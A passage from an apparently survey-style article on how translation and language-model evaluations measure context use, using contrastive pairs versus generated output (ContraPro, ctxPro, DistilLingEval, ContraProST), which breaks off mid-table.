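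A system gets an item right only if the reference has a lower surprisal than both altered copies, so either guessing or always preferring *es* would score 33%. The second baseline matters because "it" corresponded to *es* in the training data about four times as often as to *sie* and almost six times as often as to *er*. The antecedent is in the same sentence in 2,400 items, in the previous sentence in 7,075, and further back in the other 2,525.

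The table compares a system that translates single sentences with the best of the systems that also had the previous sentence.

| | Single sentence | With context |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2017 news | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| BLEU, 2018 news | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| BLEU, ContraPro sentences | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| ContraPro accuracy | 44% | 60% |
| Items with *es* | 85% | 87% |
| Items with *er* | 17% | 45% |
| Items with *sie* | 31% | 48% |

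Context raised accuracy by 16 points but BLEU by only about one point or less, even on the ContraPro sentences, which all contain a tested pronoun. Nearly all the improvement was on *er* and *sie*, because the single-sentence system already gave *es* higher scores by default. That default also explains why the single-sentence system was right 38% of the time when the antecedent was one sentence back but 67% when it was more than three sentences back, although its input included neither antecedent. The right answer is *es* in 331 of the 442 most distant items.

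Müller and colleagues warn, as Sennrich had for LingEval97, that a system that ranks the reference translation first may still produce a different one. They add that this may happen with systems that use context because the earlier German sentences come from the reference when the system scores an item, but from its own output when it translates a document.

### Politeness, names and missing verbs in Russian

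Pronouns like "it" account for only a small share of the errors that arise between sentences. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, had a system translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian, one sentence at a time. In 7% of the pairs, annotators found both translations good separately but wrong together. Of these pairs, a quarter switched between the familiar and formal Russian words for "you", and only 6% had an error involving a pronoun like "it".

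The researchers then built test sets for the most frequent problems. One covers the form of "you", another covers names with two Russian versions, such as *Dzhuliya* and *Yuliya* for Julia, and the other two cover words that English leaves out. In "No one believed me. But she did", for example, Russian needs a full verb where English has "did". A system has to take "believed" from the previous sentence, but the single-sentence system wrote "said".

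| Test set | Items | Single sentence | Context-aware decoder | DocRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of "you" | 3,000 | 50.0 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| Names | 2,000 | 45.9 | 58.1 | 80.6 |
| Noun ending after an omitted verb | 500 | 53.0 | 72.2 | 86.4 |
| Omitted verb | 500 | 28.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 |

The score of exactly 50.0% for "you" follows from the test's design. Each passage appears once in familiar and once in formal Russian, and the wrong copy switches the form in the last sentence. A system that cannot see the earlier sentences prefers the same form both times, so it is right once and wrong once, whichever form it prefers.

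The context-aware decoder first translates each sentence separately, then revises the result using the sentences before it. Its BLEU score was 32.38, against 32.40 for the single-sentence system. Across training settings, its BLEU ranged only from 32.31 to 32.45, while its accuracy on names ranged from 48.7% to 65.0%. Rarity only partly explains why BLEU changed so little. If a name has two possible translations, a system that always uses the same one may match the reference every time or never, so consistency does not raise BLEU on average.

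*Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation*, a second paper by the same researchers (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), introduces DocRepair, which corrects a finished Russian translation without seeing the English. Its high scores on "you" and names show that these pairs mostly test whether the Russian is consistent with itself. DocRepair raised BLEU by 0.7, and people compared 700 of its corrected passages with the uncorrected versions. They preferred the correction in 35% of cases and the uncorrected version in 13%, and saw no difference in the rest. Here the written translations improved along with the pair scores, although the comparison did not record which corrections people liked.

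### Two systems with the same COMET score

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, found a much larger discrepancy between pair tests and free generation. They trained several English–German systems of the same size on passages of up to 250 tokens. The systems differed in where the passages came from.

The training data came from web pages that exist in both languages and from back-translation, in which a machine translates German documents into English and the system learns to turn the English back into the original German. One system, called the mixed system here, took passages from both sources. The back-translation system took passages only from the back-translated documents and used single sentences from the web pages.

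| | Mixed | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 2022 news and other texts | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| COMET, same texts | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| ContraPro accuracy, all items | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| Wrote the right pronoun, antecedent in the same sentence | 74.3% | 73.2% |
| Wrote the right pronoun, antecedent in an earlier sentence | 47.8% | 70.5% |

The COMET scores are multiplied by 100 and are not percentages. The two systems have similar COMET scores and ContraPro accuracy, and the mixed system has a slightly higher BLEU score. But in the systems' own translations of the ContraPro sentences, the back-translation system produced the right pronoun far more often when the antecedent was in an earlier sentence.

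The accuracy figures cover all 12,000 items, while 47.8% and 70.5% cover only the 9,600 with an earlier antecedent, so the mixed system's 76.5% and 47.8% are not directly comparable. Averaging the last two rows of the table, weighted by number of items, gives comparable figures for all 12,000 items. The mixed system wrote the right pronoun about 53% of the time and the back-translation system about 71%.

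The different coverage also cannot explain why the gap between the systems is so much smaller in the pair test. If the back-translation system also led by 22.7 points in the pair test on items with an earlier antecedent, the mixed system would have to lead by 84 points on the other 2,400 items to bring the overall scores within 1.4 points of each other. The French version of ContraPro gave a similar result. Pair accuracies were 95.1% and 94.8%, but accuracies for writing the right pronoun were 62.5% and 77.3%.

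### Why the mixed system wrote "es"

The figures for each pronoun show where the mixed system went wrong. These are for items with an earlier antecedent.

| Right pronoun | Mixed | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| *es* | 94.3% | 88.8% |
| *sie* | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| *er* | 20.7% | 58.8% |

The mixed system did better on *es* and much worse on the other two, so it apparently wrote *es* too often. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt suggest that it did so because *es* is more frequent in the training data.

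They then repeated the translation test, but gave each system the reference translation up to the word before the pronoun and let it continue from there. The mixed system now wrote the right pronoun 72.2% of the time, an increase of 24 points, and the back-translation system did so 71.1% of the time, an increase of less than one point.

The mixed system could therefore make a German pronoun agree with its antecedent, but it did so reliably only when the German text before the pronoun came from a human translation. In the sentence about the bat, the pronoun is the first word, so the two conditions differ only in the German of the earlier sentences. A pair test always supplies the human translation of those sentences, so it could not detect the problem.

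The training data may explain these results. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt argue that many bilingual web pages may contain machine translation. If a machine translated those pages one sentence at a time, their German would often have *es* where *er* or *sie* was right, and the mixed system would have learned from whole passages of such German. In back-translated documents, by contrast, the German is the original text. However, the experiment does not show how much of the web data was machine-translated.

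Ranking the right pronoun higher and writing it are still related. When the researchers trained ten systems of different sizes on the same data, pair accuracy rose from 65.2% for the smallest to 75.5% for the largest, and the share of right pronouns written rose from 58.4% to 69.4%. When the training data changed, however, the system with the higher pair accuracy wrote the right pronoun less often. A further system, which the researchers trained on public data, had a pair accuracy of 83.4%, against 77.9% for the back-translation system, but wrote the right pronoun 64.3% of the time, against 70.5%.

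These systems are three years old and small by current standards, so their scores are only of historical interest. But pair accuracy can still be a poor basis for comparing systems with different training data, especially if some were trained on machine-translated text.

### COMET on pronoun-heavy text

COMET is at least somewhat sensitive to pronouns. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt also used it to score the systems' translations of the ContraPro sentences, and then their translations of the sentences that directly follow in the subtitles, which should contain fewer difficult pronouns.

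| System | ContraPro sentences | Following sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 21.4 | 31.4 |
| Mixed | 27.8 | 33.9 |
| Back-translation | 32.4 | 34.7 |

The back-translation system scored 4.6 points higher than the mixed one on the first set and 0.8 points higher on the second. The two tied on WMT's texts. COMET scores can thus reflect better pronouns if the test set has enough of them, but even then the score does not show that the pronouns caused the difference.

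### Checking the words a system writes

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt turned ContraPro into a generation test to measure how often a system writes the right pronoun. The system translates the English, and its output passes if it contains the right pronoun and neither of the wrong ones, ignoring capitalization. This tests the text users see and needs no access to probabilities, but matching words is a crude way to judge a translation.

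First, it can mark correct German as wrong. One ContraPro item has the English "You took the statue out? No, it wasn't there", and the reference uses *sie* for the statue. Everyday German also allows *die*, as in *Nein, die war nicht da*, but a translation with *die* fails because it lacks *sie*. A system that translates "car" as *der Wagen* and then correctly writes *er* also fails if the reference has *das Auto* and *es*.

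The rule can also give credit for an unrelated pronoun, because the software does not distinguish *sie* from *Sie*, the formal word for "you". In the invented example "Do you know if it works?", "it" is a machine, which is feminine in German. The translation *Wissen Sie, ob der funktioniert?* wrongly uses a masculine word for the machine, but it passes because the software counts *Sie* as *sie*. If "it" is a printer, which is masculine, the correct translation *Wissen Sie, ob er funktioniert?* fails for the same reason.

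These faults affect every system, so they could produce a 23-point gap only if they affected one system far more than the other. They also would not explain why the mixed system did better on *es* and worse on *er* and *sie*. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt checked some outputs by hand and concluded that the large gaps are real but small ones probably mean little. An older pronoun test, PROTEST, handled the problem by having human judges review the outputs that failed the automatic check.

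Generation tests lose their advantage if the software supplies too much of the answer. Some of the Russian items depend on wording in the earlier Russian sentences, so the software has to give the system those sentences first. Under this setup, the mixed and back-translation systems had nearly the same generation scores on the items about "you", 16.5% and 16.9%, although their pair accuracies were 91.6% and 95.0%. The matching rule may also have lowered the generation scores, since a Russian sentence can be polite without containing the exact word in the reference.

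### ctxPro: generation tests in seven languages

ContraPro covers one English word and one target language. Wicks and Post generalised the method in ctxPro, a set of rules and software that finds sentences whose translation depends on context. It works between English and German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Russian. The phenomena it covers include gendered pronouns, formal "you", omitted verbs, noun endings in Polish and Russian and, for translation into English, the choice between "it" and "she" or "he".

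ctxPro is a generation test from the start. Its matching rule is looser than the one for ContraPro, as an output passes if the expected word appears anywhere in it, even next to a wrong one. Wicks and Post tried it on DeepL, a commercial translator that accepts surrounding text, with and without the five preceding sentences. These are the results for English into German.

| | Expected word, no context | Expected word, with context | COMET, no context | COMET, with context |
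|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of "it" | 48.1% | 73.3% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Form of "you" | 44.0% | 53.6% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Omitted verb | 7.8% | 40.0% | −0.27 | 0.04 |

COMET scores rose with context for pronouns and verbs, in sentences chosen because they need context. They did not change for "you", even though DeepL used the expected form almost ten points more often. Wicks and Post suspect that COMET represents formal and familiar forms as near-synonyms. The 53.6% is also hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because the preceding sentences often don't show how well two people know each other, so either form may be acceptable.

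The ctxPro rules rejected about a quarter of ContraPro's *er* and *sie* items and over three quarters of its *es* items. Many of the rejected *es* items contain an "it" that refers to nothing in particular, as in "It was your duty". Müller and colleagues had relied on the English alone for these items because their German software could not trace *es* to an antecedent. A system that prefers *es* by default gets such items right without using context. A high ContraPro score on *es* is therefore weak evidence that a system uses context, and the scores on *er* and *sie* are more informative.

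ctxPro has errors too. In a sample of 100 French pronoun items, the researchers found 92 that were clearly correct.

### Combining the tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers widely accepted that general metrics are not enough for this task. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of context-aware translation with language models, calls BLEU and chrF ill-suited to it. The survey also describes an experiment in which random context barely changed the models' scores on automatic metrics, and concludes that the models do not use context properly. But a model that uses context only for an occasional pronoun could produce the same result, because changing a few pronouns would barely affect the scores.

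Recent studies often report a targeted test together with general metrics, but few check the pronoun a model writes in its own translation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) gave 12 language models 200 English–French items in which the gender of a pronoun depends on the previous sentence. The models first chose between two translations when prompted, so the study did not use surprisal. They then wrote their own translations.

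Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy in the choosing task from 92% to 97% on the half of the items kept for the final test, but lowered GPT-4's from 95% to 88%. In the writing task, reasoning raised both models' BLEU scores, from 49 to 54 and from 49 to 53, and left COMET almost unchanged. Reasoning therefore seemed to hurt GPT-4 in the first task and help it in the second. However, Ataee and colleagues scored the written translations only as whole sentences, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 wrote more of the pronouns correctly or matched the reference more closely elsewhere in the sentence.

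In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) turned ctxPro back into a pair test by replacing the expected word with another from the same category. They wanted to know which attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, help it choose the right word. Pairs suit this purpose because the researchers can measure how a small change inside the model affects its choice between two fixed sentences. But the replacement word does not always fit the sentence grammatically, so a model can reject some of the wrong sentences without using the context.

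They also trained single attention heads of a small language model, EuroLLM 1.7B, to attend more to the antecedent or, for one head, to the English pronoun. Attending more to the antecedent raised the model's ContraPro accuracy from 83.1% by 2.0 to 2.7 points, and attending more to the English pronoun raised it by 1.0. COMET stayed at 0.786 and BLEU fell by 0.02 to 0.5 points. The general metrics are useful here for checking that the training did not make translation worse overall. But Maka and colleagues did not count the correct pronouns in the model's own translations, and the 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt that a gain of this size in pair accuracy means there were more of them.

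*Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Dhankhar, Gain and colleagues, 2025) used a pronoun score to train an English–German model. The model wrote up to ten translations of each sentence and was then trained on the one with the highest score. The score was positive if the translation had the same pronoun as the reference and negative if it had a different one. It was larger when the model was more confident at that position.

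| Score used to pick translations | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training with context) | 25.6 | 81.2 |
| Pronoun only | 0.07 | 16.8 |
| Overall quality only | 21.6 | 80.1 |
| Both | 27.0 | 81.9 |

When trained on the pronoun score alone, the model learned to produce the pronoun with high confidence, but the rest of the sentence became much worse. A pair test might not have revealed this, since it supplies the rest of the sentence. Adding an automatic estimate of overall quality prevented the deterioration and gave the best BLEU and COMET scores. The model trained on both scores had also received more training than the one in the first row, so the choice of translations may not explain the whole gain. Dhankhar and colleagues did not separately measure how many pronouns the final model got right.

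## Testing for errors that translation systems do not make

Sennrich warned in 2017 that a system can fail a minimal pair without making the same error in its own translations. To see how misleading such failures can be, Vamvas and Sennrich used minimal pairs to test English–German systems for two errors that the systems almost never make. If pair accuracy predicted what a system writes, the systems should have scored close to 100%. Any clear shortfall is a false positive, because the systems rarely make these errors when they translate.

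### "Ding" and the hypercorrect genitive

The first unlikely error is vague language. German speakers often say *Ding* ("thing") when they can't think of a noun. A program made the altered copies by replacing a random noun with *Ding*. For example, the Prague stock exchange plunges "towards thing" instead of "towards the end of trading".

The second is hypercorrection, in which people trying to speak well use a prestigious form in the wrong place. The preposition *seit* ("since") takes the dative in standard German, as in *seit dem Tag* ("since the day"), but some speakers use the more formal-sounding genitive, *seit des Tags*. The altered copies use the genitive after *seit* or one of several rarer prepositions.

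Both errors are rare in the training text, and people's reasons for making them, forgetting a word or trying to sound educated, don't apply to a translation system. Vamvas and Sennrich also found both to be very rare in machine translations, whatever the quality of the system, though they give no counts. For comparison, they tested two errors that systems are known to make: dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause.

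They trained three large systems, with 270 million parameters each, on 42.9 million pairs of English and German sentences. They then produced three smaller systems, with 51 million parameters each, by distillation, in which a small system learns from a large system's translations of the English training sentences instead of the original German. The large systems averaged 37.3 BLEU on news text and the distilled ones 35.7.

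Vamvas and Sennrich made two versions of each test. In one, they introduced errors into human reference translations, as LingEval97 does. In the other, they used machine translations of the English sentences, a quarter each from Amazon, DeepL, Google and Microsoft.

| Error | References | Pairs | Large systems | Distilled systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced by *Ding* | human | 18,647 | 99.1% | 94.7% |
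| | machine | 18,659 | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Hypercorrect genitive | human | 3,404 | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| | machine | 635 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Dropped *un-* | human | 408 | 94.0% | 78.3% |
| | machine | 180 | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Omitted clause | human | 1,104 | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| | machine | 1,025 | 87.7% | 86.3% |

With human references, the distilled systems failed 8.8% of the genitive pairs and 8.6% of the subject–verb agreement pairs. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that the systems make the two errors about equally often.

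Vamvas and Sennrich found the same problem in a stronger system, the combination of models that Facebook entered in WMT's 2019 competition. With human references, the system failed 5.8% of the genitive pairs and only 1.2% of the *un-* pairs, so the implausible error looked more serious. With machine references, it got every pair right in both tests.

Even with machine references, its accuracy on omitted clauses was only 87.1%, and Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that strong systems still leave out clauses. This accuracy does not measure how often they do so, because even surprisal per token can favour a shortened copy.

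### How far a pair is from the system's own translation

One of the *Ding* pairs shows how these false positives arise. The English source is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment". These are the per-token surprisals from one distilled system.

| German version | "the committee" | "the appointment" | Surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own translation | *der Ausschuss* | *die Ernennung* | 0.09 |
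| Human reference | *das Gremium* | *die Personalie* | 3.61 |
| Its altered copy | *das Gremium* | *die Ding* | 2.34 |
| Amazon's translation | *der Ausschuss* | *die Ernennung* | 0.09 |
| Its altered copy | *der Ausschuss* | *die Ding* | 1.25 |

The human translator's *Personalie* ("personnel matter") is good German, but the system gives it a lower probability than *Ding*, even when *Ding* has the wrong article. The pair has a surprisal difference of 2.34 − 3.61 = −1.27 and counts as a failure. With Amazon's wording, the difference is +1.16. The system's own translation used *Ernennung*, not *Ding*.

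Vamvas and Sennrich measure how far a test set is from what a system would write, and call this the distributional discrepancy. For each pair, they take the sentence the system prefers, right or wrong, and compare it with the system's own translation. Using surprisal per token, $S$, the measure is

$$\text{distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\min\big(S(a_i),S(u_i)\big)-S(\hat y_i)\Big]$$

where $a_i$ is the right sentence, $u_i$ the wrong one and $\hat y_i$ the system's own translation. The distance for the committee pair is 2.34 − 0.09 = 2.25 with the human reference and zero with Amazon's translation, which is identical to the system's own.

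Across the four tests, the average distance for the large systems was 1.2 to 1.3 with human references and 0.3 to 0.4 with machine references. For the distilled systems, it was 2.5 to 2.8 with human references and 0.7 to 1.1 with machine references. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 2.7 means that the tokens of the preferred sentence are typically about 15 times less probable than those of the system's own translation. Vamvas and Sennrich intend the measure for comparing test sets on one system and caution against using it to compare systems, because different systems' scores may be on different scales.

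### Why distilled systems do worst

Vamvas and Sennrich attribute the distilled systems' low scores to the fact that these systems never learned directly from human translations. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) report experiments with five translation directions. The large systems reproduced only 18.4% of the human training translations word for word, so the small systems saw only that share of them.

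Despite this loss, Dankers and Raunak's distilled systems translated better than systems of the same size trained on the human translations. Earlier researchers attributed the benefit of distillation partly to the large system's more uniform output, which contains fewer ways of translating the same thing. A small system can learn one common wording well, but it then has little basis for judging a less common one.

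Size may also play a part, because Vamvas and Sennrich's distilled systems had less than a fifth of the large systems' parameters. The experiment included no small system trained on human translations, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

### Whether machine references just make the test easier

Commercial systems make mistakes too, so Vamvas and Sennrich checked the machine references, mostly automatically, by looking for the tested word in both translations. In the *un-* test, for example, they accepted a machine translation if it had the same negated word as the human one. If it had the word without *un-*, they checked it by hand. Most of these cases were errors in the human reference, so the new version also corrects some faulty labels. When the machine translation was wrong, they used it as the incorrect sentence in the pair and wrote the correct one themselves.

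If the machine translation had neither word, they dropped the item. This removed the question "Why did Judah lose its land and temple?" from the genitive test. The human translator wrote *mitsamt dem Tempel* ("together with the temple"), and a distilled system slightly preferred the wrong *mitsamt des Tempels*, by 2.55 to 2.58. DeepL wrote *und seinen Tempel* ("and its temple"), which has no preposition to test.

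The machine version loses items for which the human translator chose an unusual wording, and those are likely to be the hard ones. In the genitive test, 2,769 more pairs came from human references than from machine references. The large systems failed about 157 of the human-written pairs and the distilled systems about 300, so all these failures could be among the lost items. Scoring the human-written pairs for only the 635 remaining English sentences would show how much of the gain comes from dropping items, but Vamvas and Sennrich do not report this comparison.

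Tang and Qu filtered grammar benchmarks with a language model, and dropping items raised scores. Scores were 14.5 points lower on the valid pairs that the filter rejected than on the rest, even when pairs were compared by surprisal per token, as Vamvas and Sennrich do. The size of the effect may be different in translation.

The *Ding* test is better evidence that wording matters by itself. Almost any translation contains a noun to replace, so the test kept its size, yet the distilled systems' failures fell from about 990 to about 240. Lost items cannot fully explain the improvement on the clause test either. That test has 79 fewer pairs with machine references, but even if the distilled systems had failed all 79, removing them would have raised accuracy only from 71.3% to about 77%, and the actual score was 86.3%.

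Vamvas and Sennrich concede that machine translations may contain the tested words only in clear contexts, without the difficult cases that human translators produce. They consider this bias desirable because they want to predict what a system does with text like its own. They published the machine-based pairs as DistilLingEval, which covers eight error types. On the four types not in the table above, the distilled systems scored 87.9% to 94.4% with human references and 97.9% to 99.8% with machine references.

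### What human-written pairs are still good for

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine references for predicting a system's output and human references mainly for testing its robustness, meaning how well it handles text it would not have produced. Programs that complete a human's translation need this robustness, and so do systems with a fixed terminology. If a company requires the term *Gremium* for "committee", the system has to continue correctly after a word to which it assigns a low probability. In such cases, low scores on human references are a real warning, even if the error never appears in ordinary use.

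They also interpret grammar tests with random or nonsensical sentences, including BLiMP, as tests of how a model handles improbable input. Language models write well but are poor at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones, and Hu and colleagues connect this contrast to what other researchers call the "generative AI paradox".

Human wording can also make a system look better than it is. In the pronoun tests, one system chose the right pronoun far more reliably when the preceding German was a human translation than when it was the system's own.

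### Weighing the verbs a model is likely to use

When a language model continues a text, there is no single best translation to compare its output with. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) instead looks at all the verbs a model might write next. Agreement tests usually try a few verbs that a researcher has picked. Newman and colleagues argue that such tests don't show whether the model can conjugate an arbitrary verb in a given sentence, or whether the verbs it is likely to write have the right form.

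To answer the first, they compute pair accuracy over a long list of verbs, all with equal weight. For the second, they compute the share of probability that goes to correct forms:

$$\frac{\sum_{v}P(v_{\text{right}}\mid c)}{\sum_{v}\big[P(v_{\text{right}}\mid c)+P(v_{\text{wrong}}\mid c)\big]}$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the sentence given to the model, and $v$ runs over the verbs in the list. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns "are" a probability of 0.6, "is" 0.1, "exist" 0.1 and "exists" 0.2. The model scores 100% on a test that uses only "is" and "are", and 50% on one that weights "be" and "exist" equally. Its probability-weighted score is 70%, which is how often it would produce a correct form.

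For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the list had 1,265 verbs.

| Position of the verb | Picked verbs | All verbs, equal weight | Probability on correct forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a clause, as in "The bankers knew the officer smiles" | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| After a prepositional phrase | 96% | 76% | 84% |
| BLiMP's agreement pairs | 91% | 75% | 82% |

The last column is a share of probability, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. In the first row, GPT-2 XL gave the wrong form a higher probability than the right one for 35% of the verbs, but those verbs were so unlikely that wrong forms got only 4% of the probability. Some of these errors may not be real, because a word like "experience" after "the officer" could be a noun, as in "the officer experience". That ambiguity does not arise when a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb.

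Hand-picked verbs can also make a model look worse than it is. In "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the test verbs were "like", "hate" and "love". BERT, which fills a gap using the words on both sides, gave "like" a higher probability than the correct "likes" and scored 67%. But the verbs it rated most probable were "meet", "encounter", "see" and "face", and it gave the correct form of all four the higher probability.

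Models scored up to 40% lower on verbs to which they gave low probability. In sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, BERT would produce a correct verb form 91% of the time if it sampled from all words, and 97% if it sampled only from the most probable words that together make up 60% of the probability. Vamvas and Sennrich note that covering every possible continuation is impractical for many uses. They use machine references instead for translation, where a system could produce far too many sentences to list.

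In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) saw the same pattern in Pythia-70M, a small open model. After "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave the incorrect verb "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Such errors were common among improbable verbs but did not occur among probable ones, so they would rarely appear in text the model generates.

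To keep such noise from dominating their measure of the model's preference for singular verbs, they weighted each verb by $-1/\ln p$, where $p$ is the combined probability of its two forms. This is a compromise between Newman and colleagues' two scores. A verb with a combined probability of 0.2 is about 1,700 times as probable as "shoot" and "shoots" together, but it gets less than six times the weight.

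When White and Arase filled BLiMP's templates with very rare words, larger recent models lost little accuracy. Those words are rare in English generally, whereas Newman and colleagues looked at verbs that are unlikely in a particular sentence. For example, "shoots" is a common word but is improbable after "The dogs that the cat sees". White and Arase's result therefore does not show whether large models still make agreement errors with such verbs.

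## ContraProST: whether speech translators use stress and intonation

A reader could pick the correct translation in almost all the pairs in the last few sections from written text alone. Speech also carries distinctions that disappear in writing. If a speaker stresses "German" in "These are German teachers", the sentence means that the teachers teach German, and the translation is *Dies sind Deutschlehrer*. If the speaker stresses "teachers", it means that the teachers come from Germany, and the translation is *Dies sind deutsche Lehrer*. The two English sentences differ only in prosody, the linguists' term for stress, intonation and rhythm.

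Whether a translation system can use prosody depends partly on its design. A cascade transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript with a text model, which receives the same four words in both cases. A direct system translates the audio without first transcribing it, so the stress can in principle affect the result. Even so, *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems and found cascades the most reliable overall, although the newest language models with speech input matched or beat them in some settings.

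*Speech is More Than Words* (Tsiamas, Sperber and colleagues, 2024) introduces ContraProST, a test set for checking whether direct systems use prosody. It covers translation from English speech into German, Spanish and Japanese.

### From 5,605 sentences to about 1,300

ContraProST has five categories. The examples in the table are ones that the researchers gave GPT-4o as patterns to follow.

| Category | Sentence | Two meanings | German examples |
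|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence stress | They are German teachers. | they teach German / they are German | 277 |
| Prosodic breaks | John laughed at the party. | laughed while there / made fun of it | 276 |
| Intonation | You can solve this problem | statement / question | 173 |
| Emotion | The surgery went as expected. | happy / sad | 373 |
| Politeness | Can you move your car? | request / rude demand | 212 |

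GPT-4o wrote 5,605 usable English sentences, marked up each one for two ways of speaking it, and explained what each version would mean. OpenAI's text-to-speech service then read both versions in six voices. The researchers had found by trial and error that asterisks and capitals made the service stress a word and that emojis changed the tone.

The researchers selected the recordings automatically. They transcribed each one with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and discarded any whose transcript did not match the sentence. For stress, they then measured how loud, high-pitched and long the intended word was compared with the others. For intonation, they used the probability that Whisper assigned to a question mark. They kept the best voice for each version and dropped the sentence if even that voice was not clear enough, which left 2,763 sentences.

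GPT-4o also wrote the translations. Given the markup and the explanations, it produced a neutral translation and one for each version. It then chose the most fitting of the three for each version separately. The researchers dropped a sentence if both versions had the same translation, or if either translation was much longer or shorter than the neutral one. The length rule removed an angry version of "This will only take a minute" because GPT-4o had added the German for "so don't make a fuss about it".

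The final set has 1,311 examples for German, 1,294 for Spanish and 1,386 for Japanese. Filtering removed all but one of the roughly 200 sentences written to sound either sad or happy, because the synthetic voices rarely sounded sad enough for the emotion classifier. More than half of the German emotion examples contrast a neutral voice with an angry or a happy one. Only 42 German examples are of the same type as "These are German teachers".

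### Two recordings and two translations

An ordinary contrastive pair has one source and two translations. ContraProST has two sources as well, and the system should prefer a different translation for each. Let $X_a$ be the recording with stress on "German" and $X_b$ the one with stress on "teachers". Let $Y_a$ be the translation with *Deutschlehrer* and $Y_b$ the one with *deutsche Lehrer*. If $f(Y\mid X)$ measures how well a translation fits a recording according to the system, then

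$$h(X)=f(Y_a\mid X)-f(Y_b\mid X)$$

is the system's preference for *Deutschlehrer* after a given recording. Tsiamas and colleagues use two conditions, which they call global and directional. In terms of $h$, they are:

$$\text{strict (global):}\quad h(X_a)>0\ \text{ and }\ h(X_b)<0$$

$$\text{lenient (directional):}\quad h(X_a)>h(X_b)$$

The strict condition requires the system to prefer the right translation for both recordings, while the lenient one only requires the stress to move the system's preference in the right direction. A system that always prefers *deutsche Lehrer*, but less strongly when the speaker stresses "German", passes the lenient condition and fails the strict one.

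A system that ignores prosody has the same preference, $c$, for both recordings. If the test scored each recording as an ordinary pair, the system would be right for one and wrong for the other, and would score exactly 50%, like the single-sentence system on the Russian pairs about "you". It cannot pass the strict condition, because $c$ would have to be both above and below zero. Text-only quality metrics also score 50% on these recordings, and *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that metrics with access to the audio do no better than chance either.

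Such a system passes the lenient condition about half the time, so the baseline for that condition is 50%. The two recordings differ in small ways unrelated to the meaning, such as the voice, and these differences shift $h$ slightly at random, making $h(X_a)$ larger about half the time. Without them, both values would be exactly $c$, and the system would fail the lenient condition too, since $c$ is not greater than $c$.

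Random shifts can also produce a strict pass, but only if the system has almost no underlying preference between the two translations. If its preferences were random, it would choose correctly for both recordings in a quarter of the examples. A strict score well below 25% therefore means that the system usually prefers one translation too firmly for the prosody to reverse it.

### Correcting for what the model prefers without audio

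Some of these firm preferences have nothing to do with the source. A model may prefer *deutsche Lehrer* simply because it is the more common phrase in German text. To remove such source-blind preferences, Tsiamas and colleagues divide the probability of a translation by the probability the same model gives it with an empty recording:

$$f(Y\mid X)=\frac{p(Y\mid X)}{p(Y\mid \text{no audio})}$$

For a cascade, they give the text model an empty source sentence instead. Their formula also divides both probabilities by the length of the translation, but the length cancels out in the ratio. The logarithm of $f$ is the surprisal without audio minus the surprisal with it, so the score measures how much the recording lowers the translation's surprisal.

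In the following invented example, the correction changes the result.

| Surprisal (bits) | No audio | "German" stressed | "teachers" stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dies sind Deutschlehrer* | 26 | 13 | 15 |
| *Dies sind deutsche Lehrer* | 20 | 8 | 7 |

*Deutsche Lehrer* has the lower surprisal after both recordings, so the system fails the strict condition without the correction. But the recording with stress on "German" lowers the surprisal of *Deutschlehrer* by 13 bits and that of *deutsche Lehrer* by 12. The other recording lowers the surprisal of *Deutschlehrer* by 11 bits and that of *deutsche Lehrer* by 13. With the correction, the right translation scores better for both recordings, so the system passes.

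The correction is incomplete because the English words can also create a preference. If the training data nearly always pairs "German teachers" with *deutsche Lehrer*, those words make that translation more likely however someone says them, and this preference does not appear when the recording is empty. The lenient condition is less affected because it compares the same two translations across two recordings of the same words.

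### The most accurate cascade and the least sensitive output

Tsiamas and colleagues added a second score to check the translations that systems generate freely. The system translates each recording, and the learned metric xCOMET rates how well its output matches each of the two translations. These ratings replace $f$ in the two conditions. A system that produces the same sentence for both recordings fails both conditions, so the baseline for this score is close to zero instead of 50%.

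These results cover five of the systems and are averaged over the three languages. The last column is the ordinary xCOMET score, which compares each output only with the correct translation.

| System | Type | Probability: lenient / strict | Free generation: lenient / strict | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
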